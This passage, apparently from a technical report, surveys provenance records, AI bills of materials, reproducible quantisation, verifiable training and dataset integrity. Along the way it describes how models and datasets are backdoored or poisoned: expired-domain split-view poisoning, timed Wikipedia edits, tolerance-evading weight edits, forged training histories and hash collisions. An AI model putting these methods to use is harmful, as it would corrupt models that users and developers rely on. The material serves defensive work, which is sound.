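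This works only if the platform hashes the bytes it loads. If it copies the expected digest from a settings file, the record lists a90b and the chain looks intact, even though the model descends from the altered copy. SLSA permits this at level 2, where the job itself may fill in the list of inputs. The records contain only what their signers wrote down, so somebody would have to repeat the training to confirm that 7c41 produces a90b.

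The publisher can also search the same records in the other direction, from inputs to outputs. Suppose the publisher discovers that someone planted false documents in dataset 7c41. The search starts with a set that contains only 7c41. Each pass finds every record that has an input in the set and adds that record's outputs to the set. The search stops when a pass adds nothing new. The first pass finds the base model a90b. The second finds the fine-tuned model e2d7 and, say, a summarising model that another team made from the same base. The third finds the quantised model 18c6.

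The search covers only the records that the searcher can see. The publisher doesn't have its customers' internal records, so it would have to announce the bad digest and let each customer search. Searching for an exact digest can also miss the same false documents in other datasets. If another firm collected the same web pages a day later, its dataset would contain those documents but have a different digest. A match doesn't prove harm, since later training may have removed the effect, but the company can use matches to decide which models to test or withdraw first.

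### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program, with details such as versions and licences. Companies use SBOMs to check whether a newly discovered fault affects them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to models, datasets and their documentation. The main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, which were both first designed for ordinary software.

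A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the contents of a product in fine detail, whereas SLSA provenance describes one production run more coarsely. SLSA's developers judged the existing SBOM formats a poor fit for their purpose, but the two can support each other, because a provenance record can show how an SBOM was produced. A plain SPDX or CycloneDX file carries no proof of who wrote it, but a publisher can add that proof by putting an SPDX document inside a signed in-toto statement.

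Governments have begun to define what these bills should contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its G7 partners released joint guidance on SBOMs for AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, though the law firm expects it to help with some duties under the EU AI Act. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) wrote the document between August 2025 and February 2026 and grouped the recommended elements into clusters. CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, lists models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and dependencies among them.

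AI systems are also software, so the guidance doesn't replace ordinary SBOMs. In July, CISA and agencies from many other countries updated the general list of elements in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026). The Australian agency among them, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises starting with those elements and adding AI-specific ones where necessary.

### How complete are the records on Hugging Face?

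Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much of this information is already available for public models in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They selected the models with more than 100 downloads from a snapshot of 2.94 million on Hugging Face, then ran an OWASP tool that reads each model's page and files and generates a bill of materials in CycloneDX format. This produced 97,940 usable bills, but the models' publishers did not write or sign any of them.

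The tool scores each bill out of 100. The mean was 54.31, and the scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7. Even that mean is flattering, since 20 of the points are for basic fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which every bill had. The individual fields are more informative:

| Information in the bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a version-controlled repository | 58.70% |
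| Training or other datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

About 61% of the bills list no dataset, so an investigator can't use them to find models descended from a bad dataset. Even when a bill names a dataset, the name doesn't identify the version without a digest. Nearly every bill has a description, but only 211 descriptions contain more than placeholder text, so counting filled fields overstates how much a reader learns.

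The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 bills. Such a consistent absence suggests that the tool failed to extract these fields, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may have affected the results. The dataset figure is more credible because it varies with the care publishers take. Of the models with a linked paper, 65% listed a dataset, compared with 35% of those without a linked paper.

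The information behind a high score may be second-hand. Many of the 269 models with the top score were quantised or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. Whoever converts a model can copy the original's documentation, whether or not it still applies. Writing the bill of materials during training would be better, because the platform can then hash the real inputs. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this and signs the result.

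### Records for a model's whole life

Publishers may also want to keep their data and methods confidential, which conflicts with demands for transparency. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) addresses this conflict with a framework from Intel Labs that collects verifiable records from training through deployment. The framework uses trusted hardware and transparency logs to protect the records and to limit access to the data while the pipeline runs. A digest also helps with confidentiality because it lets a publisher commit to a dataset without showing it, but outsiders then can't examine the data they are relying on. The Intel researchers built a prototype from open-source tools and tested it on two example pipelines, which is limited evidence of how it would handle a large training run.

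*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) extends the chain to the model's individual answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It has one author and no standing as a standard, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026.

Sharif proposes signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantisation and the deployment, and a signature on every output. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so changing an earlier record breaks the link. The quantisation record includes the rounding error in each layer, so users can reject a model whose errors are unusually large. A malicious change hidden within normal rounding error would pass this test.

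The proposed chain has no separate record for fine-tuning, and its record for weights has a field for the training data but none for a parent model. The company in the example would have to add that field to write its third record. The omission is serious because the scheme is meant to cover the whole life of a model, and many models are modified versions of others.

### Does a signature only move trust to the signer?

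Sharif's sample record for training data includes the entries "all_licensed": true and "documents_flagged": 0. A customer can verify the signature and still not know whether the licences exist or how carefully anyone looked for bad documents. A sceptic can object that signing shifts the customer's trust from the file to its signer, which is often the company that produced the file.

The objection is largely correct. SLSA explicitly does not cover producers who intend to do harm, and it accepts that users have to trust some platforms. In Sharif's scheme, the provider's root key ranks above all other keys. He concedes that an attacker who obtains it can forge the entire chain, and a dishonest provider already has it.

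Moving trust to a different signer can still help if that signer is easier to examine. SLSA's developers argue that users of open-source packages can rely on a few well-protected build platforms instead of thousands of developers with permission to upload. This argument is weaker for an AI developer that trains on its own cluster, because the same company is the producer, builder and signer.

Even then, a signed record makes the signer accountable. If a signed statement turns out to be false, customers who kept it can show who made it, even if the publisher has quietly rewritten the model page. A signed record that lists an unlicensed dataset is also good evidence against whoever signed it, so CoSAI seems wrong to claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". Producers may respond to this legal risk by recording as little as possible, which is a reason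 for buyers to specify the fields they require.

Different parties can also compare their signed records. If a data supplier withdrew version 7c41 in May and the publisher's record shows training on 7c41 in June, a customer with both records can see the problem without access to the data. Two contradictory statements by the publisher about the same digest would expose the publisher just as clearly, provided that the recipients compare them. An attacker may have to compromise several organisations to hide a change from such comparisons. This benefit disappears if one party signs everything and nobody else holds a record that could contradict it.

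The case for provenance records is strongest when the signers are honest and somebody has attacked them or made a mistake. CoSAI expects records to speed up incident response but offers no measurements. That is plausible, because a company with records can search for every model that descends from a bad dataset. Without them, it has to ask each team which copy of the base model they used, and the engineers who know may have left.

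## Can anyone confirm that a published model came from its stated source?

Users of a provenance record normally have to believe whoever signed it. For some steps, a third party can instead use re-derivation, which means repeating the step on the recorded inputs and comparing the resulting bytes with the published file. If the bytes match, it no longer matters whether the person who first ran the step was honest.

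The idea comes from reproducible builds in ordinary software. Programmers publish source code, but people run a compiled version, and an attacker who controls the compiling machine can add something that isn't in the source. If several independent people compile the same source and get the same bytes, an attacker would have to control all their machines to tamper with the result unnoticed. Many early obstacles were trivial, such as timestamps that build tools wrote into the output. After a decade of work, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, come out identical when testers build them twice in deliberately varied environments. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) quotes this figure and measures how far quantised language models fall short of it.

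### The signed file and the file people run

People who run a language model on their own computer often download a GGUF file, the format used by the program llama.cpp. It holds quantised weights, typically about four bits each. The model's publisher signs the full-precision weights, but somebody else usually makes the GGUF file, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. Whoever makes the GGUF file can sign it, but that signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor. To confirm that the GGUF file came from the signed weights, someone has to quantise those weights again and compare the results.

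Liu and Tsai write the quantised file as *Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*), where *T* is the quantisation step and the five inputs are:

- *W*, the full-precision weights;
- *θ*, the recipe, which sets the number format of each tensor (a tensor is one array of weights, such as a single matrix in a layer);
- *C*, the calibration data, here a file of statistics on which weights matter most, which the quantiser gets by running the model over sample text;
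- *M*, everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and the template for formatting chats;
- *E*, the build environment: the version of the quantising program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

The compiler can affect a model's weights through rounding. The program stores weights in small blocks, each with one scale and a short code per weight, so that a weight is roughly scale × code. It searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, repeatedly calculating *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors do this in one instruction and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. The results can differ in the last digit. When two candidate scales are almost tied, that difference can change which scale the program chooses, and then the codes in the block change too.

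Liu and Tsai compiled the same version of llama.cpp on an Apple computer (processor type arm64) and a Linux machine (x86, the Intel and AMD type) and quantised the same file on both. The resulting files differed between the machines in three of the four formats they tried. With a compiler setting that forbids the combined instruction, all four matched. The setting had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with it and 10.744 without, a difference within the noise. The setting was not the default in llama.cpp, although a proposal to make it the default was open in September 2026.

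### Why 0 of 198 does not mean impossible

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which held no GGUF weights. For the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could find the full-precision weights, the version of the quantising program, the calibration file (if there was one) and any detail of the build environment, and found that no repository had all four.

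The weights and calibration data were available for 148 repositories, or 111 if we count only those that held a full-precision copy themselves. No repository fully described its build environment. Nineteen model pages named the llama.cpp release, but none stated the compiler, processor type or rounding setting.

This result measures disclosure. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so even a careful publisher's file would fail that part of the test, though the publisher could still have put the details on the model page. A verifier can also guess the environment and try to rebuild the file. A match with the published digest confirms the source, but a mismatch could mean either a wrong guess or tampering.

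Liu and Tsai tested how far guessing gets by trying to re-derive eight files from four repositories, two formats each. Working only from the model pages and the files they offered, they recovered one. They lacked the exact recipe and the rounding setting. The pages listed a standard recipe, "Q4_K_M", but for three of the models the publisher had stored some tensors at a higher precision than that recipe does. With both the exact recipe and the rounding setting supplied, they recovered seven of the eight files on x86 and five on arm64.

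The missing information was hardly secret, since the quantised file's header contains the recipe and an ordinary x86 build of the right release already rounds the right way. Liu and Tsai therefore conclude that a verifier willing to guess could re-derive at least 3 of the 198 files. The true number is probably much higher, but nobody has measured it. All four repositories belong to a single publisher, who discloses more than most, so the trial is weak evidence of how other publishers' files would fare.

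Two of the three failures on arm64 were due to a single tensor in each file, where different codes represented the same blocks of zeros. Those copies would behave identically but fail a comparison of digests. The eighth file, which failed on both processors, came from an older release of llama.cpp, whose compiled code depends on the exact processor of the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best one reproduced 170 of 339 tensors.

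They could not recompute the calibration file either. Starting from the same text and model, they matched none of its 186 entries exactly. The typical error was about 5 parts in 100,000, but using their version instead of the publisher's changed 141 of 335 tensors in the quantised model. A publisher that wants others to check its work has to release the calibration file itself and record its digest.

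They propose that the quantiser sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would repeat the step and publish whether the bytes matched, so ordinary users wouldn't have to. If every honest build gives the same bytes, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file. However, the check starts from *W*, so it would pass weights designed to become harmful once quantised.

### How much can hide in a small tolerance?

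A simpler check would accept a file that nearly matches the rebuilt one. Without tampering, differences between builds are small. Between two builds of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.22% of the weights changed, typically by about 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in their tensor. Tampering with a four-bit code moves it by at least one step, typically about 27% of a standard deviation. A verifier could therefore ignore small changes and count the large ones.

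Liu and Tsai tested such a rule. It flags a model if more than 0.19% of the weights have changed by over a tenth of a standard deviation, which was the largest share they saw between honest builds. An attacker could still change about two million of the model's 1.1 billion four-bit weights without being flagged, and could choose changes that do more than random ones might. By editing only the numbers that represent one word, each by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked in two of three attempts, and none of their statistical tests detected it. An exact comparison of digests would have.

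Checking a random sample of blocks has a similar weakness. If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* blocks and the verifier re-derives *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one altered block is about 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*) when the sample is a small part of the whole. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, the verifier has to re-derive about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one is altered, the verifier has to re-derive 95% of the model for the same chance, so sampling saves little work.

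### Why training rarely gives the same bytes twice

Training is harder to repeat because computers round after every addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the split varies with the type and number of GPUs. In some operations each thread adds its share whenever it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing and can change from one run to the next. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *CertiSum* that chip makers round intermediate results differently in low-precision formats, so even a fixed order can give different bits on chips from two vendors. When they ran the same 8-billion-parameter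 model on four GPUs instead of two, some of its predictions changed before any training. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave exactly the same result.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism as the same machine repeating its own result, and reproducibility as different hardware producing results that match bit for bit. Determinism now adds fairly little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported 2% for the deterministic mode in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese frontier model, as deterministic from end to end. Determinism helps a developer's own engineers find faults. To repeat the training, an outsider would also need the training data and, in practice, the same software and similar hardware. The same paper notes that the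 deterministic mode of PyTorch, the most common training framework, holds only for one release on one platform.

### Replaying a training run

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get the same results from two different GPUs. Both GPUs compute at higher precision than the model needs and then round. Their results differ only in the last digits, so they usually round to the same number. When a result lies close to the boundary between two rounded values, one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor uses the log to round the same way.

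The trainer and the auditor each store digests of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the training was as stated. If they differ, the two sides work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then repeats only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to see who is wrong. The drawback is that the auditor must first repeat the entire training run. *Verde* (2025) uses a similar dispute procedure, but its RepOps library fixes the order of operations on all hardware, so no log is needed.

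Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B. They published its training data, code and regular checkpoints, along with a digest of the model's state at every step. Anyone can replay a single step on one ordinary machine and compare the resulting digest with the published one. The team also had to make the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs and replace the random number generators, because an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw different numbers from the same starting value.

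Rhyner and colleagues instead made the order of addition irrelevant. Numbers in a 4-bit format have so few digits that a sum of their products often fits into the GPU's 24 bits of precision without rounding, and a sum without rounding is the same in any order. While the model trains, their software uses little computation to check whether sums fit, and it recomputes the rest exactly. In their experiments, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results, although the software always uses the slower exact method for attention and some other operations.

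| Method | Largest run | Where the bytes agree | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | Higher-precision arithmetic and stored rounding logs |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens, 48 GPUs | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times the usual training time |
| CertiSum | 200 steps of an 8-billion-parameter model | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | Steps 12% to 77% longer |

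The overheads are measured against different baselines: Donaghy and colleagues compare with ordinary 16-bit training, and Rhyner and colleagues with their own inexact 4-bit version. Still, the drop in overhead from several times the baseline to a fraction of it is encouraging, if it holds in runs longer than 200 steps. Both sets of figures come from the methods' developers.

Donaghy and colleagues say that the run ends in a single hash that definitively proves how the model was trained, but it proves this only once somebody has replayed every step. At the speed they measured on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, a full replay would take about 110 days, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If the trainer slipped undisclosed data into one of the 80,957 steps, volunteers who checked 1,000 steps at random would have a 1.2% chance of finding it. The volunteers also depend on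 RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library.

### Approximate checks and how to fool them

Before exact replay was practical, researchers tried to verify training while allowing for differences between runs. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) introduced a method in which the trainer hands over the dataset, the weights at regular intervals and a list of the examples used in between. The verifier repeats some of the intervals and accepts each one if the resulting weights are within a distance *δ* of the claimed ones, which allows for hardware noise. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole training run.

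An attacker can also exploit the tolerance. Suppose a thief has copied the final weights and wants to fake a training history for them. He invents a series of checkpoints so close together that each gap is smaller than *δ*. Then he alters the training examples slightly until a training step on them hardly moves the weights. When the verifier repeats an interval, the weights stay close to both the starting checkpoint and the next one, so the interval passes. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced attacks with altered examples, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes this version. Jia and colleagues had suggested checking the largest jumps first, but in this attack every jump is small.

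A publisher could also use a false training history to hide a dataset it had no right to use. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if two different histories for one model both pass verification, some examples appear both to have been used in training and not to have been. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) has a weaker goal, security against rational attackers, who cheat only when it is profitable. That may not stop someone who is willing to lose money to plant a backdoor.

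*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes proof-of-training-data, which adds tests that need little enough computation to run on every interval. One test checks whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the data that supposedly came right before it, since models tend to do so on examples they have just seen. Choi and colleagues say their tests together deal with all the attacks published by then. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always overfit in this way. Donaghy and colleagues add that a backdoor may need only a few examples, which a statistical test can miss. The verifier also sees the full training record, including the data, which most companies would refuse to hand over.

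### Proofs that keep the data secret

Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to solve this last problem. They let a trainer prove that a computation ran as stated without revealing the weights or the data. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short value like a Merkle root that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The trainer then turns the training step into a huge set of equations between whole numbers and proves that it knows values for all the intermediate results that satisfy the equations. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less.

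Producing the proof takes a great deal of computation, because it has to account for every intermediate number and GPUs are not built for this kind of arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the published measurements. The largest demonstration of proving actual training steps in its list is VeriLoRA, which covers models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so a run of 1,000 steps would need about one and a half to three days of proving. Some customers might accept that, but VeriLoRA only covers the training of a small adapter on a fixed base model.

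Proving full training takes much longer. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proved the training of VGG-11, a small, old image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues report that this took 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes per iteration. Training a large language model takes many thousands of iterations on far bigger batches.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a model's test score instead. In their protocol, the trainer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves what score the model gets. Proving the score took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, counting only the operations their prototype covers. Although the protocol's name stands for a proof of training,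 it doesn't show how the model was made, so a company that had copied its weights from a competitor would pass.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the chance of proving a false statement is negligible. But the statement covers only what the equations encode. Xia and colleagues measured systems that convert the model to whole-number arithmetic first, so the proof is about the converted model. Similarly, a commitment to a dataset shows that the trainer used that dataset and no other, but not where the data came from.

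### Comparing weights when there is no record

Most models on Hugging Face come with nothing to replay and no signed chain to follow. That leaves only the weights, which can show whether two models are related. In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool for checking this. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes how it works.

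The tool first compares the two models' configurations. If that comparison is inconclusive, it computes five measures from the weights and combines them into a score from 0 to 1. One measure compares the weights in corresponding layers, which show almost no correlation if the models were trained separately. Another uses the geometry of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, because fine-tuning leaves it largely intact. The tool ignores tokenizers when it calculates the score, since unrelated models often share one.

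Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The tool was right on 107 pairs and recognised all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantised versions. The reported error rates imply that it missed three related pairs and matched one unrelated pair. According to Cisco, the errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one trained to imitate it. Cisco selected the pairs and produced the figures itself. The article also says that the first stage classifies two models as related if their architectures are identical, which seems to conflict with its own point that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights.

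The tool can help expose false claims, such as when a publisher says that it trained a model from scratch but the weights closely match those of a well-known model. But a match doesn't show which model came first, who made the changes or how many steps lie between them. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also distil it, which is the kind of change that defeated the tool in Cisco's test. The scan mode compares a model with fingerprints of about 150 base models. At the benchmark's rate of one false match per 56 unrelated pairs, a full scan would produce two or three false matches.

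A signed chain identifies exact files, whereas a similarity score has to ignore differences in order to match a fine-tuned model to its base. The tampered copy that completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" is a close relative of the original, and a similarity score would almost certainly classify it as one.

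## How can large and changing datasets be protected?

A signed chain of provenance records can reach back to the training data, where it ends in a digest that identifies one exact file. But few large datasets stay unchanged for long. Training jobs usually shuffle the records before each pass, and the new order changes the digest. A job that streams data from storage can't check the data against a single digest until the last byte has arrived. If someone filters out a few records or corrects one label, comparing the old and new digests doesn't show how much of the dataset changed.

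Some datasets contain only a list of web links, not the pictures or text themselves. A digest of the list covers the links but not the content they lead to.

### Buying a share of a dataset for $60

The dataset LAION-5B consists of five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules discourage maintainers from redistributing such collections. Each user therefore downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer did. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could exploit this delay. The attack is called split-view poisoning because the maintainer saw one image at an address and the user receives another.

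An attacker can take control of images in a dataset without breaking into a website, by buying domain names that their owners have let lapse. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten image datasets and priced the lapsed ones. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%. Older datasets had a larger share of images on expired domains. In PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, the share was about 6.5%. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

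These shares are small, but some attacks need very few examples. The researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, replaced. The model then misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second experiment, also with 1,000 images, they got a safety filter to label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker can't edit the captions in the published list, so the researchers picked domains whose images already had suitable captions.

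To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six domains from each, logged the requests and returned an error for every image. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for traces of earlier attacks and found none. The one domain that looked suspicious belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements on it.

### An edit timed for the snapshot

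Wikipedia publishes its text as complete snapshots, which developers use for training. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, so vandalism added at a random time would probably not appear in a snapshot. But English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copied the articles in order of their ID numbers, and published its progress. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the edit would stay in that snapshot permanently even if volunteers reverted it an hour later.

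Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated from past reversions that this attack, which they called frontrunning, could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

A digest doesn't help here, because the snapshot with the false sentence is the genuine one. The remedy has to come before publication. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit that an attacker could keep in place for only two and a half hours would have about a 90% chance of missing the snapshot. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that about 90% of malicious edits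 would be reverted within a day, and half within five minutes.

### Digests for links, and images that changed honestly

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes that maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a digest of each image along with its address. The user's download program hashes what it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. This stops the attack if the maintainer is honest and computed the digest before the attacker bought the domain, since a digest computed afterwards would match the attacker's image.

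The drawback is that the digest also changes when a website recompresses, resizes or crops an image for ordinary reasons, or replaces it with a sharper version. The researchers had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

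A perceptual hash gives similar images similar values, so a resized photograph still passes the check. The COYO-700M dataset came with such hashes. The check catches accidental changes to an image's content, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Since the first version of the paper, six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, have added SHA-256 digests of their images. Carlini and colleagues also added a verification option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released after the paper, among them Falcon RefinedWeb, came without digests. Digests also help only if they are checked. PubFig and FaceScrub had them before the study, but nearly all the scripts people used to download those two datasets didn't check them.

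### Removing one record from a million

A maintainer who holds the data can commit to it in a way that doesn't require rehashing everything after a small change. With a single digest of the whole file, removing one record from a dataset of a million means reading and hashing the other 999,999 again.

A signed list of per-record digests makes it much easier to remove a record. At 32 bytes per digest, the list for a million records is 32 megabytes. The maintainer deletes the record's line, hashes the shortened list and signs the hash. Users can compare the old and new lists to see which record was removed.

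To delete a record from a Merkle tree, the maintainer replaces its leaf with a "deleted" marker and recomputes the 20 digests between that leaf and the root. Removing the leaf entirely would move every later record one place to the left and change most of the tree beyond that point. The maintainer has to store the whole tree, about 67 megabytes, or rebuild it for each change.

Lattice hashing needs no tree. It computes a digest for each record and adds them up:

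LtHash(*M*₁, …, *M*ₖ) = *h*(*M*₁) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

Here *h*(*M*ᵢ) is a row of numbers derived from record *i*. The hash adds the rows column by column, and "mod *q*" means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing each column's sum by *q*. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes a version with 1,024 columns of 16 bits, so *q* is 65,536 and the result is 2 kilobytes. The company uses it to check configuration data that its servers pass on to one another.

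A small example with two columns and *q* = 10 shows how removal works. Three records have the rows (7, 2), (5, 9) and (6, 4). The columns add up to 18 and 15, so the hash modulo 10 is (8, 5). To remove the second record, the maintainer subtracts its row, which gives 8 − 5 = 3 and 5 − 9 = −4, or 6 modulo 10. The new hash is (3, 6), the same as the hash computed from scratch for the two remaining rows, whose columns add up to 13 and 6. To remove one of the million records, the maintainer hashes it and does 1,024 subtractions, however large the dataset is. To correct a record, the maintainer subtracts the old row and adds the new one.

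| Commitment to a million records | Work to remove one | Checking one record alone |
|---|---|---|
| One digest of the file | Hash the other 999,999 | Not possible |
| Signed list of digests | Delete a line, hash 32 MB | Compare with its line |
| Merkle root | Hash the marker and 20 digests above it | 20 helper digests, 640 bytes |
| Lattice hash | Hash one record, subtract | Not possible |

In every case the maintainer then signs the result, since anyone can do the arithmetic.

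The subtraction works because LtHash is set homomorphic, which means that if two sets *S* and *T* have no record in common, LtHash(*S*) + LtHash(*T*) = LtHash(*S* ∪ *T*). A team that filters out a third of a dataset can therefore publish one hash for the records it kept and another for those it dropped. The two hashes must add up to the supplier's signed hash. If they don't, something else changed after the supplier signed the dataset.

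Addition also gives the same result in any order, so shuffling the records doesn't change the total. Gan and Ghodsi use this property in Sentry for training data that come from several suppliers. As each shuffled batch arrives, their software sorts the records by supplier and adds each record's digest to that supplier's running total. After the last batch, it compares the totals with the signed ones. By then the model has trained on the data, so a failed check means discarding the run or returning to an earlier checkpoint. With a Merkle tree, the software could reject a bad record on arrival, but each record would need 640 bytes of helper digests, which is a lot when the record is a single sentence.

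The sum has weaknesses that an ordinary digest doesn't. If a record appears 65,536 times, its contributions add up to zero in every column, so an attacker could insert 65,536 copies of one document without changing the hash. Giving each record a permanent ID, hashing the ID with the content and refusing duplicate IDs prevents this. (The ID shouldn't be a row number, because deleting row 5 would then renumber all the rows after it.)

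The sum also has to be long. Gan and Ghodsi use only 64 bytes, which is ample for an ordinary hash function but too short for a sum. An attacker who controls a million records, for example on a compromised hub, could prepare about 20 million harmless-looking variants of each, then use the generalised birthday attack to find a combination that adds up to the signed value. For 64 bytes this takes roughly 2⁴⁴ hash computations, which a few GPUs could do within days, but for Facebook's 2 kilobytes it is infeasible.

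### The same record must give the same bytes

All these methods hash bytes, and two programs can store the same record, such as a sentence, a picture or a table row, as different bytes, which produce different hashes. For example, one program may write the letter é as a single character and the other as an e followed by an accent. A canonical encoding is a fixed rule for turning a record into bytes before hashing. It sets the order of the fields, the character encoding and the number format, and it puts a length before each field, as the DSSE signing envelope does.

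Gan and Ghodsi hash an image's decoded pixels instead of its stored file, so lossless recompression doesn't change the digest, but resizing does. The decoding method also has to be fixed, because two JPEG programs can round the same pixel differently. In their description, the digest covers only the image, and the label is stored next to it. The label has to be hashed together with the image, or an attacker could relabel every picture without changing a digest.

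Embeddings are harder to protect because the same number can be stored as different bytes, which produce different hashes. A retrieval index stores each passage with an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and finds passages by comparing these lists. The number 0.1 has different bytes in 32-bit and 64-bit formats, some machines store a number's bytes in reverse order, and zero and minus zero are equal in arithmetic but differ in their bytes. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes a scheme called VectorPin that fixes one byte form for such lists. It signs a hash of the list along with a hash of the source text and the name of the embedding model, so a verifier can tell an altered list from a swapped passage or a different model. Wanger wrote the software in two programming languages and tests both versions on the same examples to check that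 they produce identical bytes.

Databases cause a further problem when they compress the numbers in an embedding. According to Wanger, the popular database Qdrant stores each number in 8 bits by default. A signature over the original 32-bit numbers fails on the compressed ones, even though nobody has tampered with them. An operator can keep the originals and check those, but then the check doesn't cover the compressed copy that the search uses. Alternatively, the operator can sign the compressed copy and sign it again whenever the settings change. Recomputing the embedding from the text isn't a reliable test, since another GPU may give different last digits.

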